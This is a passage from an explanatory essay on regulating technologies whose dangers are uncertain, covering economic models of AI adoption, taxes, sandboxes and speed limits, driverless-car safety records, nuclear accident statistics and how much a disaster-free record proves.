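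Firms may also adopt in the wrong order. If the sectors that could do the most harm to others face the least risk themselves, the most dangerous uses come first. Counting the sectors that have adopted would not reveal this problem, since the total could be right even if the wrong sectors had adopted.

### What taxes, sandboxes and speed limits can repair

A tax on using the new technology can correct both the speed and the order of adoption if the government sets it separately for each sector. The tax should equal the expected damage that the firm ignores, which is the yearly chance that a disaster arrives and traps the sector in using the technology, multiplied by the present value of the damage to everyone else. For the sector just described, with social damage of 4 and private damage of 2, the tax at 2.6 percent growth would be about 30 percent of output after 20 quiet years and about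 12 percent after 40. Growing capability pushes the tax up by raising the possible harm, while each quiet year pushes it down by making that harm less likely. The tax eventually falls to zero only if λ, which governs the speed of learning, exceeds the technology's growth rate.

A government may not know enough to set hundreds of separate taxes. A single tax for all sectors delays adoption most among the firms with the most to lose privately, but it cannot change the order in which sectors adopt. It can restore the best outcome only if private and social damages rank the sectors in the same way. Acemoglu and Lensman show that when the rankings are exactly opposite, the best uniform tax keeps every sector from adopting until a certain date and then lets them all adopt at once.

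For such cases, Acemoglu and Lensman propose a regulatory sandbox. Sectors whose social damage falls below a chosen level may use the new technology freely, and the others may not use it until a set date. This changes the order of adoption, which a uniform tax cannot do. When firms ignore part of the damage, a well-chosen sandbox always improves on leaving them alone, and when the two rankings are opposite, it does at least as well as any uniform tax. However, it does not slow the firms inside the sandbox, so combining it with a tax generally works better than using either alone. They compare the sandbox to the European Commission's proposal for the EU AI Act, which set stricter rules for uses such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement.

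These remedies assume that regulators and firms agree on how likely a disaster is. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, drop that assumption. In their model, developers' beliefs about the risks differ, the regulator cannot observe those beliefs, and a tax equal to the harm done to others no longer produces the best outcome. A developer who is sure the product is harmless will release it when a more worried one would hold back. The paper proposes that the regulator choose between immediate release and a sandbox trial, then use the trial's results to decide between public release and withdrawal. This sandbox produces evidence, whereas the one in Acemoglu and Lensman's model only keeps dangerous sectors out while evidence arrives from elsewhere.

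Koh and Sanguanmoo consider a firm that may know more than the regulator and may also be more willing to gamble, because it takes a larger share of the gains than of the losses. They recommend an adaptive speed limit. The regulator caps how far the technology may scale up in each period and revises the cap as news arrives. The firm pays nothing below the cap and can go as slowly as it likes. A firm that chooses to go slowly has usually learned something worrying, and society benefits from its caution even if the regulator doesn't know the reason. In the model, the cap gives the best guaranteed result across everything the firm might know and every degree of recklessness.

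The adaptive speed limit is the only policy with that guarantee that a regulator would always want to keep to later, at least when the technology has a finite number of possible scales. This matters because a firm that expects the rules to change can scale up to influence the new ones. To set the cap, the regulator still has to judge how likely and how bad the hazard is. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the cap and how to enforce it.

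### How far the assumptions hold

Acemoglu and Lensman call their paper a first attempt and warn that its conclusions depend on its assumptions. The most important assumption is that knowledge of the danger arrives at the same rate whether or not anybody uses the technology. In their example with slower growth, about 60 percent of eventual disasters would occur before the first sector adopts. A disaster in a technology with no users reveals the danger without hurting anybody, so delay looks very attractive. They defend the assumption as a simplification and argue that people can gradually recognise many possible misuses without widespread adoption. That is plausible when laboratories can find a misuse by trying it, or when a few early users are enough to reveal it. They also accept that early use might produce knowledge, which could justify experiments in a few sectors, or that it might add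 to the risk. Gans's objection that use itself brings harms to light applies fully to their assumption.

The only news in the model is whether the disaster has happened, so the probability of a disaster falls smoothly each year without one and jumps to certainty if one occurs. The model has no near misses, alarming laboratory results or small accidents that hint at larger ones. An actual regulator would receive mixed evidence that might raise or lower the probability, and would need a policy that can tighten before a disaster as well as relax. Acemoglu and Lensman show that their results stay the same if each sector faces a separate disaster, but this does not add partial warnings. They do recommend updating the rules as society learns more. The formula also gives a quiet year a fixed and known weight as evidence, although an uneventful record is often much weaker evidence than that.

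The model requires the new technology to grow more slowly than the discount rate, since otherwise the value of the future is infinite and the planner cannot compare options. The upper end of the forecast used in the paper would put growth at 5.6 percent a year, above the discount rate of 4 percent. So the model cannot be used for the most dramatic predictions about AI, and it is least reliable when growth is just below the discount rate, where damage centuries away dominates the result.

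Acemoglu and Lensman's planner is also risk-neutral and subtracts damage from output one for one, even if the damage is human extinction. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) shows how much this can matter. It supposes, for illustration, that AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction. How long people should run the AI then depends on their relative risk aversion. If it is 1, they should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one in three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If it is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, they should not start in either case.

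At a risk aversion of 2, consumption can improve a life only up to a limit. In a second version of Jones's model, where society takes the whole risk at once, even infinite consumption would justify only a 7 percent chance of extinction. Longer lives can justify much more risk. If AI raised growth to 10 percent, the acceptable risk would be about 5 percent, but it would be 29 percent if AI also halved death rates. Jones leaves out learning, so his model cannot show when to adopt. But it suggests that Acemoglu and Lensman's planner may be too bold if the technology mostly makes people richer, and too cautious if it saves many lives. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that risk aversion and the form of the damage have a first-order effect, and leave both to later research.

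Finally, the planner knows how much damage a disaster would do in each sector. Small errors in these figures matter less than one might expect, because the probability of a disaster is falling quickly by the time these sectors adopt. A sector with damage of 10 times output should adopt about 11 years later than one with damage of 5 times. Dangers that nobody has thought of are a harder problem. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) ask how anyone could estimate in advance the damages in Acemoglu and Lensman's thresholds. Regulators of a new drug may not know how often it will injure the liver, but doctors already know what liver injury is and how much harm it does. For frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, analysts cannot yet list the events whose probabilities they would estimate.

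Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed stories of AI catastrophes and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each. The idea comes from American terrorism insurance, where the government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues expect this process to restrain exaggerated fears as well as complacency, since an underwriter can give a vivid but implausible story a low probability. Acemoglu and Lensman think it reasonable to assume that regulators have some knowledge of which sectors could do the most harm. Regulators could set up a sandbox with only that rough ranking and a date, but they would need to estimate the damage itself to set a separate tax for each sector.

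## What if dangers come to light only through use?

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* assumes that evidence of a danger builds up at the same rate whether or not anybody uses the technology. Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, instead assumes that such evidence comes only from use, as it may for damage to schooling or the spread of false information. A pause then loses its purpose, because the reason to pause is to learn about harms in the meantime, as *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in Economic Policy, explains.

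### Gans's two-period model

Gans imagines a planner who chooses how much of the economy should use a technology in each of two periods. Suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 per period, and a harmful technology also does damage of 3 per period. Partial use scales both down. The planner values the second period at 90 percent of the first. If the technology is harmful, the chance that early use reveals the harm equals the share of the economy using it, so use by half the economy gives an even chance of finding out.

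With no prospect of learning, the planner should adopt the technology fully if the probability of harm is below one third, and otherwise not at all. The table shows how learning changes the best level of adoption in the first period. In the last column, laboratories find half of all real dangers by the end of the first period, regardless of how much people use the technology.

| Prior probability of harm | Can adoption be undone? | No learning | Learning only through use | Learning only in laboratories |
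|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | No | 100% | 59% | 0% |
| 40% | Yes | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 40% | No | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The third row is the case for speed. At a prior of 40 percent, the planner expects full adoption to lose 0.2 in the first period. But by the second period the planner will know the truth, and there is a 60 percent chance of being able to carry on safely, which is worth 0.54 today. The total is 0.34, whereas a planner who waits gets nothing, because waiting reveals nothing. With b for the benefit, d for the damage and δ for the weight on the second period, full adoption is worthwhile when the prior is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb), which is 49 percent here. (The January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, which would raise the threshold to 90 percent, but the payoffs in the model require a plus. The version that Gans published in 2025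 keeps the draft's main conclusion.)

A two-period calculation probably understates the value of finding out early. If the technology could stay in use indefinitely, with each period worth 90 percent of the one before, the same calculation would favour full adoption at any prior probability of danger below 83 percent.

When nobody can undo adoption, early users remain exposed to any harm they discover. At a prior of 30 percent, adopting in a share x of the economy is worth 0.09 + 0.64x − 0.54x². The last term is the loss from that exposure. It grows with the square of x because wider use raises both the chance of discovering the harm and the number of sectors that cannot withdraw. Full adoption is worth 0.19 and no early adoption 0.09, but adopting in 59 percent of the economy is worth 0.28. The other 41 percent can still benefit from what the early users find out.

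The chance to learn from use slows down a planner who would otherwise have adopted the technology everywhere, but it can also lead a planner who would have refused it to adopt it in part of the economy. When the prior probability of danger is between 33 and 37 percent, the planner should adopt in roughly 40 to 50 percent of the economy, even though early use carries an expected loss and is irreversible. Above that range, the expected loss outweighs the value of the information.

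In the model, if the prior probability of harm is 40 percent and adoption is reversible, a trial in less than a quarter of the economy is useless, because even finding no harm would leave the probability of harm above one third. A trial has to cover at least 35 percent of the economy to be worth running. Yet *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans 2024) recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause. That advice makes sense only if a small trial reveals more of the danger than is proportional to its size, which Gans's formal model rules out by assumption.

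### What a laboratory can find

Most of the case for waiting returns if laboratory research can reveal the dangers, as the last column of the table shows. When adoption is irreversible and the prior is 30 percent, the planner should wait completely if laboratories have a better than 19 percent chance of finding a real danger in the first period. When adoption is reversible, laboratory research gives no reason to change the first-period decision, because the planner can act on the results later either way.

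The disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman is therefore about facts, and the answer will differ between hazards. Gans thinks that laboratory learning works where a product behaves the same way in the world as in the test. That is roughly true of drugs, building materials and many other physical products. Laboratory learning works less well where people change their behaviour in response to the product. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short experiment and have wider effects once everyone is using it. Tests can also make a technology look worse than it is. A study of chatbots in schools might find that they make homework harder to assess and leave pupils less motivated. If it missed the personal tuition that chatbots could provide once teachers had adapted, a regulator relying on it would hold back something useful.

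Gans also considers defences that make the damage smaller, such as better cybersecurity or retraining for people who lose their jobs. These make adoption safer but reduce the value of learning from it, because a society that can absorb a harm has less need to discover it early. At a prior of 30 percent, being able to withdraw a harmful technology after the first period is worth 0.54 if the damage is 3, but only 0.27 if defences cut the damage to 2.

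Withdrawing a technology also requires an alternative, whether old or new. Gans suggests that governments fund research on alternative designs even while one design dominates the market. He cites nuclear power, where military needs shaped early reactor choices and left the industry with designs it might not have chosen for safety or efficiency.

### A trial before release

If a limited trial can reveal a danger, someone has to decide how large the trial should be and what happens afterwards. Guerreiro and colleagues study a developer who can release an algorithm to everyone at once or test it on a limited group first. In their model, harm to other people grows with the number of users. The chance that a trial produces useful information is (n/κ)^α, where n is the number of people in the trial, κ is the number that would make useful information certain, and α is less than 1.

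That last condition makes small trials much more attractive than in Gans's model, because most of the learning comes before use has grown enough to do most of the harm. If α is one half, a trial with a quarter of the people needed for certainty still has a 50 percent chance of success, and a trial with a hundredth of them has a 10 percent chance.

Making developers liable for all the damage they cause to others works only if they agree with the regulator about the risk. Suppose a product is worth 5 to its developer and the regulator sees a 10 percent chance that it will cause damage of 100. A developer who agreed would expect to pay 10 and would not release it, but one who put the chance at 1 percent would expect to pay only 1 and would go ahead. The possibility of bankruptcy makes the problem worse, because a firm cannot pay more than it owns.

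A charge of 10 in advance would stop that release whatever the developer believed. Getting the size of the trial right is harder. The number of people a developer wants to include depends on how much it expects to gain from the results, which depends on its private beliefs. If the regulator bases the charge on what developers report, they will pretend to be more worried than they are to pay less. If it charges everyone the same, the most optimistic developers will run trials that are too large and the least optimistic will run trials that are too small.

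The solution is to limit the size of the trial directly. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as society and bears only a small part of the harm, so each wants a larger trial than the regulator does. A cap at the regulator's preferred size therefore leads all of them to choose that size, and the regulator doesn't need to know what they believe.

In an invented example, κ is 10 percent of the population and α is one half. If the regulator estimates that the ratio of expected later gain from information to expected harm now is 0.1 for each person in the trial, the best trial covers 2.5 percent of the population. A developer whose estimate is twice as high, at 0.2, would want a trial four times as large, covering 10 percent.

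After the trial, the regulator approves full release if the expected benefits now exceed the expected harms, and otherwise orders withdrawal. If the trial produces no information, the product stays off the market because the risk that justified the trial remains. Products whose expected harm was low enough at the start skip the trial.

Guerreiro and colleagues point to financial regulation as a working example. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began letting firms test new products on limited numbers of customers in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted the approach. They also cite a restricted AI release by Anthropic in April 2026.

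Their rule depends on being able to stop. If a release cannot be reversed, they conclude that the regulator should allow products whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and ban the rest, with no trial. That is stricter than Gans's result, in which irreversible use in part of the economy could still inform everyone else. The results differ because they model irreversibility by giving the second period no weight, so information gained in the first period has no value. For many products, Gans's version is more realistic. Doctors cannot undo an injury to a patient in a drug trial, but they can spare patients who have not yet taken the drug.

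A trial can also miss harms that take years to develop. Guerreiro and colleagues account for this by assuming that short-run harm is an imperfect guide to long-run harm, so some doubt remains even after a successful trial. Trials can miss deliberate misuse too, because developers who choose the participants will usually pick people they trust rather than the people most likely to abuse the product.

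### Learning from use and from time together

A single trial followed by a single decision is a crude way to handle a technology that spreads over many years. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow the regulator to learn at every step, both as use grows and as time passes. The regulator may need many users and a long time together. For example, a harm that takes ten years to appear in one user out of a million would not show up in either a month-long nationwide launch or a ten-year trial with a thousand users.

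To set the adaptive speed limit, the regulator tries to work out on its own how fast it would expand the technology if it ran the firm and had only the public evidence. That rate becomes the cap, which can halt growth after bad news but cannot reverse it.

The worst-case guarantee means that society does at least as well, on average, as it would if the regulator ran the technology itself. No policy can promise more, because the firm might know nothing that the regulator does not. The proof must show that a better-informed but more reckless firm cannot do worse. Suppose that society would gain 10 from the next expansion if the technology is safe and lose 10 if it is not, and that the firm receives the whole gain but bears only half the loss. Society would want to expand if the probability of safety were above one half, and the firm if it were above one third. When the firm declines to expand,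 it must have private evidence that puts the probability below one third, so society is also better off without the expansion. When the firm expands up to the cap, it does what the regulator would have done.

This is also why the firm should pay nothing below the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) reached a similar result in *Robust Technology Regulation* for a developer deciding how long to continue research, which should go untaxed up to a hard limit. A tax below the limit would give the firm another reason to stop, so stopping would be a less clear sign of bad news.

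A regulator has little reason to abandon the cap later, because at each date it is the level the regulator would choose on the evidence then available. This is not true of other rules. For example, a regulator might design a charge to restrain an especially reckless firm, then learn from the firm's conduct that it is not that reckless, and want to drop the charge. Rules can also fail because enforcing them no longer seems worth the effort once a technology is widespread.

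The guarantee depends on the regulator's initial beliefs. If the regulator starts out far too confident, the cap will be too high, and Koh and Sanguanmoo show only that the firm will do no worse than that mistaken plan. The model also includes only one firm. A company afraid of losing a market to a rival might expand up to the cap despite alarming private evidence, which would make the argument that caution reveals itself much weaker.

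### Errors that society can survive

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people discover how to be safe by trying things and correcting their mistakes. He criticised the demand for "trial without error", in effect the strong precautionary principle, because preventing small accidents also prevents people from gaining knowledge that could prevent larger ones. Where people cannot predict which dangers will prove real, Wildavsky preferred building resilience, the general ability to recover from surprises, to spending heavily to prevent each imagined danger.

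Trial and error works only if people survive the error, notice it and can still change course. In Gans's formula, the case for trial and error weakens quickly as the damage grows. The chance to learn raises the highest acceptable prior probability of harm from 33 to 49 percent when the damage is 3 times the benefit, but only from 1 to 1.9 percent when it is 100 times the benefit. In the two-period model, the chance to learn can never quite double the acceptable probability.

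Small trials get around this problem only if they also keep the harm small. Gans assumes that harm is proportional to use, as do Guerreiro and colleagues. That is reasonable for side effects or traffic accidents, but wrong for an engineered organism that can spread from one field or for published instructions that one reader could turn into a weapon. With such hazards, the first trial may carry most of the risk, and little of the argument for learning through use remains, however valuable the knowledge would be.

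### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are a good test of these ideas because their errors are serious but limited, and their safety can be compared with that of human drivers. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by the American research organisation RAND, compares allowing the cars on sale when they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer. Waiting did not save lives in the long run under any of the conditions explored. At best the number of deaths was about the same, and in some cases waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths. Over shorter periods the early start was better in nearly all conditions, as Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports.

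A 10 percent improvement cannot produce such numbers directly. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* cites 35,200 road deaths in the United States in one year. If driverless cars covered a tenth of all miles and were 10 percent safer, they would prevent about 350 of those deaths, compared with about 3,200 if they were 90 percent safer. The large totals depend on how an early start affects later years, when the cars are better and more numerous. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe the choice as accepting smaller risks in the short term for larger gains later, and ask how policy could encourage rapid learning.

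The comparison depends on a regulator being able to tell when a car is 10 percent safer. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so a test fleet might drive for decades before anyone could be sure of such a small difference. Regulators therefore have to allow some wider use first, on weaker evidence than the rule requires.

Early use can also go wrong in ways that set the technology back. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over after a collision is normally sensible, and engineers could easily have overlooked the case of a person trapped under the car.

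California suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks later, and the company then stopped its driverless service across the country and recalled 950 cars to change their software. The authorities could therefore reverse the deployment quickly, but learning from the accident went less well. California's regulator accused Cruise of withholding footage of the dragging, and in 2024 the company admitted giving federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging. Learning by use requires someone outside the firm to hear about the errors. RAND's totals also assume that early cars keep driving and improving, but Cruise's early accident started a decline that ended with General Motors cutting off funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024.

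Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, expanded in stages. According to IIHS, a safety research institute funded by American insurers, its cars drove 74,000 miles without a human driver in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million there in 2024. In San Francisco they drove 70,000 such miles in 2022 and 13.5 million in 2024. They began driving without a human driver in Los Angeles in 2023.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles in five metropolitan areas. Waymo calculates that they had 82 percent fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had, and 95 percent fewer causing serious injury or death, regardless of who was at fault. The 82 percent reduction amounts to 841 fewer crashes, which implies roughly 185 where human drivers would have had about 1,025. The 95 percent figure is based on very few crashes. Three months earlier, Waymo put that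 reduction at 94 percent, or 47 crashes, which implies about 3 instead of 50. Deaths alone are too rare for a useful comparison over this many miles.

Fung, Kilander and Shannon (2026), in *Building Trust Through Transparency*, caution that Waymo reports its own safety data. Outsiders can check part of it because the research has been peer reviewed and federal authorities receive the crash reports (Quartz, 2026). But calculating a crash rate also requires the number of miles driven, and IIHS found no national requirement to report that. Other companies publish little or nothing about their mileage, so the public record comes mostly from Waymo, which has the most favorable results to report. Waymo's cars also drive only on city roads that it has mapped in advance, so their record may not carry over to other places.

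A good record in ordinary traffic also does not rule out a rare failure across a whole fleet of self-driving cars. A faulty software update, or an attacker who gained control of the system, could affect every car on the same day. That risk grows with the number of cars, which is a reason to limit how fast a fleet expands even after its daily driving has proved safer than a human's.

RAND compared selling self-driving cars widely once they were slightly safer than human drivers with keeping them off the market until they were nearly perfect. Waymo took a middle course, starting with few cars in few places and adding many more as evidence accumulated. If its figures are even roughly right, limited use showed a large reduction in injury crashes long before most Americans could ride in one of the cars. Limited use could show this because cars make many trips, crashes are frequent enough to count,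 and investigators usually know within hours that one has happened.

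## How much does a period without disaster prove?

Crashes that injure people are frequent enough to count, but catastrophes are so much rarer that regulators often have to judge a technology by a record without one. Such a record puts an upper limit on how dangerous the technology is likely to be, though that limit is often higher than people expect.

### The rule of three

If a technology has a probability p of causing a disaster in each independent trial, the probability of n trials without a disaster is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. After n trials without a disaster, one can therefore be 95 percent confident that p is below about 3/n, because a higher p would have had more than a 95 percent chance of causing at least one. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this "rule of three" to surgeons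 who have not yet seen a particular complication. They take it from a 1983 paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand.

If none of the 3,000 patients in a drug trial suffers liver failure, doctors can rule out only a risk above 1 in 1,000. A drug that harms 1 patient in 2,000 would get through the trial without an injury 22 percent of the time, and would then injure about 500 of every million people who took it. Ruling out a disaster rate of 1 in 10,000 a year per installation, such as a reactor or dam, takes about 30,000 years of operation without a disaster, added up across all installations. With a hundred installations, that would take 300 years.

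In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock did the same calculation for self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would have to go 12.5 years without a death to cover that distance. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. It would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet, to show that the cars cause 20 percent fewer deaths than human drivers. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

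The rule gives a worst plausible case, so treating it as a best estimate can distort a decision. Suppose none of the 3,000 patients suffers any of ten possible side effects. Applying the rule to each side effect and adding the results gives a total risk of 1 in 100, but applying it once to all ten together gives 1 in 1,000. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns of this compounding. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends starting from what people already know about the hazard and using the full range of resulting probabilities.

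How much a period without disaster proves also depends on how soon a dangerous technology would be likely to cause one. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, a dangerous technology takes 20 years on average to cause a disaster, so 20 years without one more than halve the probability that the technology is dangerous. If a disaster took 10,000 years on average, the same period would lower that probability only from 20 percent to 19.97 percent.

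### The record of nuclear power

Nuclear power has run long enough to test predictions about rare accidents. The most serious kind is a core melt, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and melts. Published counts of core melts in the world's power reactors differ. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018) gives four in 14,766 reactor-years by the end of 2011. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) gives eight in 15,247 by the end of 2012. *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) gives ten in about 14,500.

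| Source of the estimate | Basis | Reactor-years per core melt |
|---|---|---|
| US Reactor Safety Study, 1975 | Analysis of American designs | 20,000 |
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 accidents, constant rate | 3,700 |
| Raju | 8 accidents, constant rate | 1,900 |
| Escobar Rangel and Lévêque | 10 accidents, constant rate | 1,500 |
| Escobar Rangel and Lévêque | 10 accidents, steadily falling rate | 31,000 |
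| Makers and operators of three newer designs | Analysis of possible failures | 1.4 million to 10 million |

The counts differ partly because Raju treats the three reactors that melted at Fukushima in 2011 as three accidents, while the other studies treat them as one. The studies also differ on whether to count smaller melts, such as the loss of one channel of fuel at Saint-Laurent in France in 1980. *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies* (2014) found no authoritative public list of accidents that could resolve these differences. With so few accidents, chance also makes the estimated rate uncertain. Rose and Sweeting's 95 percent confidence interval, based on four accidents, runs from one accident in 1,442 reactor-years to one in 13,548.

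The industry's predictions for newer designs are hundreds or thousands of times lower than the observed rates. Engineers make these predictions by listing the combinations of failures that could melt the core, estimating how often each part fails, and multiplying. Raju describes a 1966 assessment in which General Electric put the risk of catastrophe at one in a million a year, because three major subsystems would each fail once in a hundred years. The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. At Fukushima, the tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators at once. If each had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of 12 failing together would be about 1 in 100 billion.

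The record of old reactors cannot measure the safety of new designs, but it is a good reason to distrust estimates that assume failures are independent. The 1975 estimate is harder to judge because the study covered only American reactors. If the estimate had applied to every reactor in the world, the probability of four or more core melts by 2011 would have been below 1 percent. But American reactors had one core melt in 3,731 reactor-years, at Three Mile Island in 1979. The estimate implied a 17 percent chance of at least one over that period, so the American record alone could not refute it.

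The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal is less than one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years. Confirming that from experience would take 30,000 reactor-years without an accident, about twice as many as all the world's reactors had run by 2012. Shorter periods without an accident prove little, because even if the true rate were one core melt per 3,700 reactor-years, 443 reactors would still have about a one in six chance of running for 15 years without one.

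Each new accident tends to change the estimated rate by less than the one before. Among the four nuclear accidents that Rose and Sweeting count, Three Mile Island doubled the total, Chernobyl raised it by a half and Fukushima by a third. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque used a list of ten accidents and found that, assuming a constant rate, Fukushima raised the estimate by only 8 percent. When they assumed instead that reactors had become steadily safer, the estimated risk was lower, but Fukushima more than tripled it. In the model they prefer, where the rate can drift and recent years count for more, Fukushima raised the estimated risk tenfold. The more weight a model gave to the quiet years before 2011, the more its estimate changed after the accident.

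### Learning from near misses

Analysts can learn more from a short record by counting near misses, a method called accident-precursor analysis. A disaster usually requires several failures together, and some of those failures occur without the others. Analysts estimate the rate of disasters by multiplying how often a dangerous situation arises by the chance that it becomes a disaster.

Suppose a group of reactors runs for 10,000 reactor-years without a core melt but loses normal cooling 20 times. If engineers think the backup systems would fail in 1 of every 50 such cases, the estimated rate of core melts is 20 × 1/50 ÷ 10,000, or 1 per 25,000 reactor-years. The rule of three would show only that the rate is below about 1 per 3,300 reactor-years.

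Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979) estimated the frequency of core melts from a record that included near misses. They then adjusted this estimate to account for the Reactor Safety Study, which they treated as the opinion of one expert whose critics might be right. *A Bayesian Escalation Model to Predict Nuclear Accidents and Risk* treats severe accidents as lesser incidents that happened to escalate, and revises the estimated rates as new incidents occur.

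Near misses can also show what needs fixing. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, but they found the fault in time. Eighteen months later, a valve stuck open in the same way in a reactor by the same manufacturer at Three Mile Island. The operators made the same mistake and didn't correct it before part of the core had melted.

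The method's weak point is its estimate of the chance that an event will escalate, which can be far too low if one event can disable several safeguards. Analysts may also remember the near misses that came before a disaster and overlook similar ones that were not followed by one. Including smaller events creates a statistical problem too. When Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2014) added less serious accidents in *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents*, accidents no longer looked independent.

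Minor incidents can become less frequent without major ones declining as much. ISHN's *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say* describes a study of more than 200 nuclear accidents by researchers at the University of Sussex and ETH Zurich. They found that accidents had become much less frequent, but estimated that disasters on the scale of Fukushima were still more likely than not to occur once or twice a century.

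### Why a quiet record can mislead

The rule of three assumes that every trial tests the same thing under the same conditions, which isn't true of a technology that changes quickly. Suppose that 1,000 systems are in use and that each year's redesign halves the relevance of all earlier experience. This year then counts as 1,000 system-years, last year as 500, the year before as 250, and so on, for a total that never exceeds 2,000. However many years pass without a disaster, nobody can rule out a disaster rate below about 1 in 667 per system per year.

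Experience with an earlier version keeps some value when designers change only a few parts and can test those separately. Changes may also make a technology safer, in which case judging it by the old record would overestimate the danger. Rose and Sweeting found that reported nuclear incidents and accidents fell from 10 per 1,000 reactor-years in 1963 to 4 in 2010, although a smaller set of more serious events showed no clear improvement. Experience with a weaker version is less reassuring if the new version can do something harmful that the old one could not.

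When use is growing fast, a record without disasters is weaker evidence about the coming year, even if the technology stays the same. After N system-years without a disaster, the rule of three implies that the average number of disasters in the next N could be as high as three. If use doubles every year, next year's use will be about as large as all past use combined, so even a perfect record, however many years it covers, cannot rule out an average of three disasters in the coming year. If slower growth keeps next year's use to a tenth of all past use, the limit falls to 0.3.

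Attempts to misuse a technology are not independent trials, because attackers choose when to act and may wait for better tools or for defenders to relax. Most aircraft hijackers in earlier decades wanted hostages, money or passage to another country, and experience with them did not prepare airlines for the attacks of September 2001. Carpenter and colleagues add that attacks may come in clusters after someone discovers a new weakness or a technology passes a capability threshold. The rate of attacks may therefore be close to zero for years and then rise suddenly.

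However, if many people want to misuse a technology, some will be incompetent or too impatient to wait, and their failed attempts are a kind of near miss. A period without disaster is more reassuring if the police or the technology's owner could have detected such attempts and found few. It is much less reassuring if misuse would leave no trace, or if only a few patient groups have the skill to attempt it.

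The most extreme disasters may be missing from the record because nobody survives to record them. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this bias the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper on the risk of human extinction. If there were 100 safe planets and 100 dangerous ones, and disasters wiped out the inhabitants of 90 of the dangerous planets, people on the other ten would see the same disaster-free history as people on the safe planets. Nobody still alive could have seen anything else, so that history seems to give them no evidence about which kind of planet they live on.

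One reply is that 100 of the 110 inhabited planets are safe, so someone who knows only that their planet is inhabited has good reason to think it is safe. Philosophers disagree about whether survival should count as evidence in this way. The dispute matters little for reactor accidents or drug injuries, which leave plenty of witnesses. For disasters that could end humanity, researchers can look for evidence that would exist whether or not anyone had survived. Craters on the Moon, for example, help show how often large objects strike this part of the solar system.

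### Evidence that does not require a disaster

Testing whether a technology can do harm is often quicker than waiting to see whether it does. A lock manufacturer, for example, can pay skilled locksmiths to attack a new lock. If they succeed, the manufacturer learns of the weakness before anyone loses property. If they fail after a serious attempt, that is better evidence that the lock is secure than a year without burglaries, when perhaps nobody tried to break it. AI developers test their models for dangerous capabilities on the same principle. A reassuring result holds only until attackers have better skills or tools than the testers had.

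Kalra and Paddock recommend studying accident risks through simulations, tests of difficult situations and limited pilot studies. They expect some uncertainty to remain when self-driving cars go on sale, so they also propose rules that require new evidence and a scheduled review.

When nobody can run a realistic test, regulators have to rely on expert judgment, but experts on rare disasters seldom find out whether their estimates were right. Analysts using structured methods therefore ask several experts separately for numerical estimates, test the experts on questions with known answers, and give more weight to those who do well.

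*Dark Speculation* applies a similar discipline to disasters that have never happened, by having writers imagine them and underwriters price them. In one sample story by Carpenter and colleagues, a terrorist uses an AI system to choose a nerve agent, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and spreads it through the New York subway. Once the underwriters have priced a story, the organisers publish a revised estimate of the total risk, and the writers write another story. Each round prices a disaster that nobody had previously imagined. The details also suggest where to intervene, for instance by monitoring requests to the AI system or supplies at laboratories.

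An analyst who counts only past disasters misses most of this risk. Suppose a scenario exercise describes a kind of disaster that has a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year and would cost $400 billion, for an expected cost of $2 billion a year. An analyst who would have thought of only a quarter of that risk without the exercise would have underestimated it by $1.5 billion a year.

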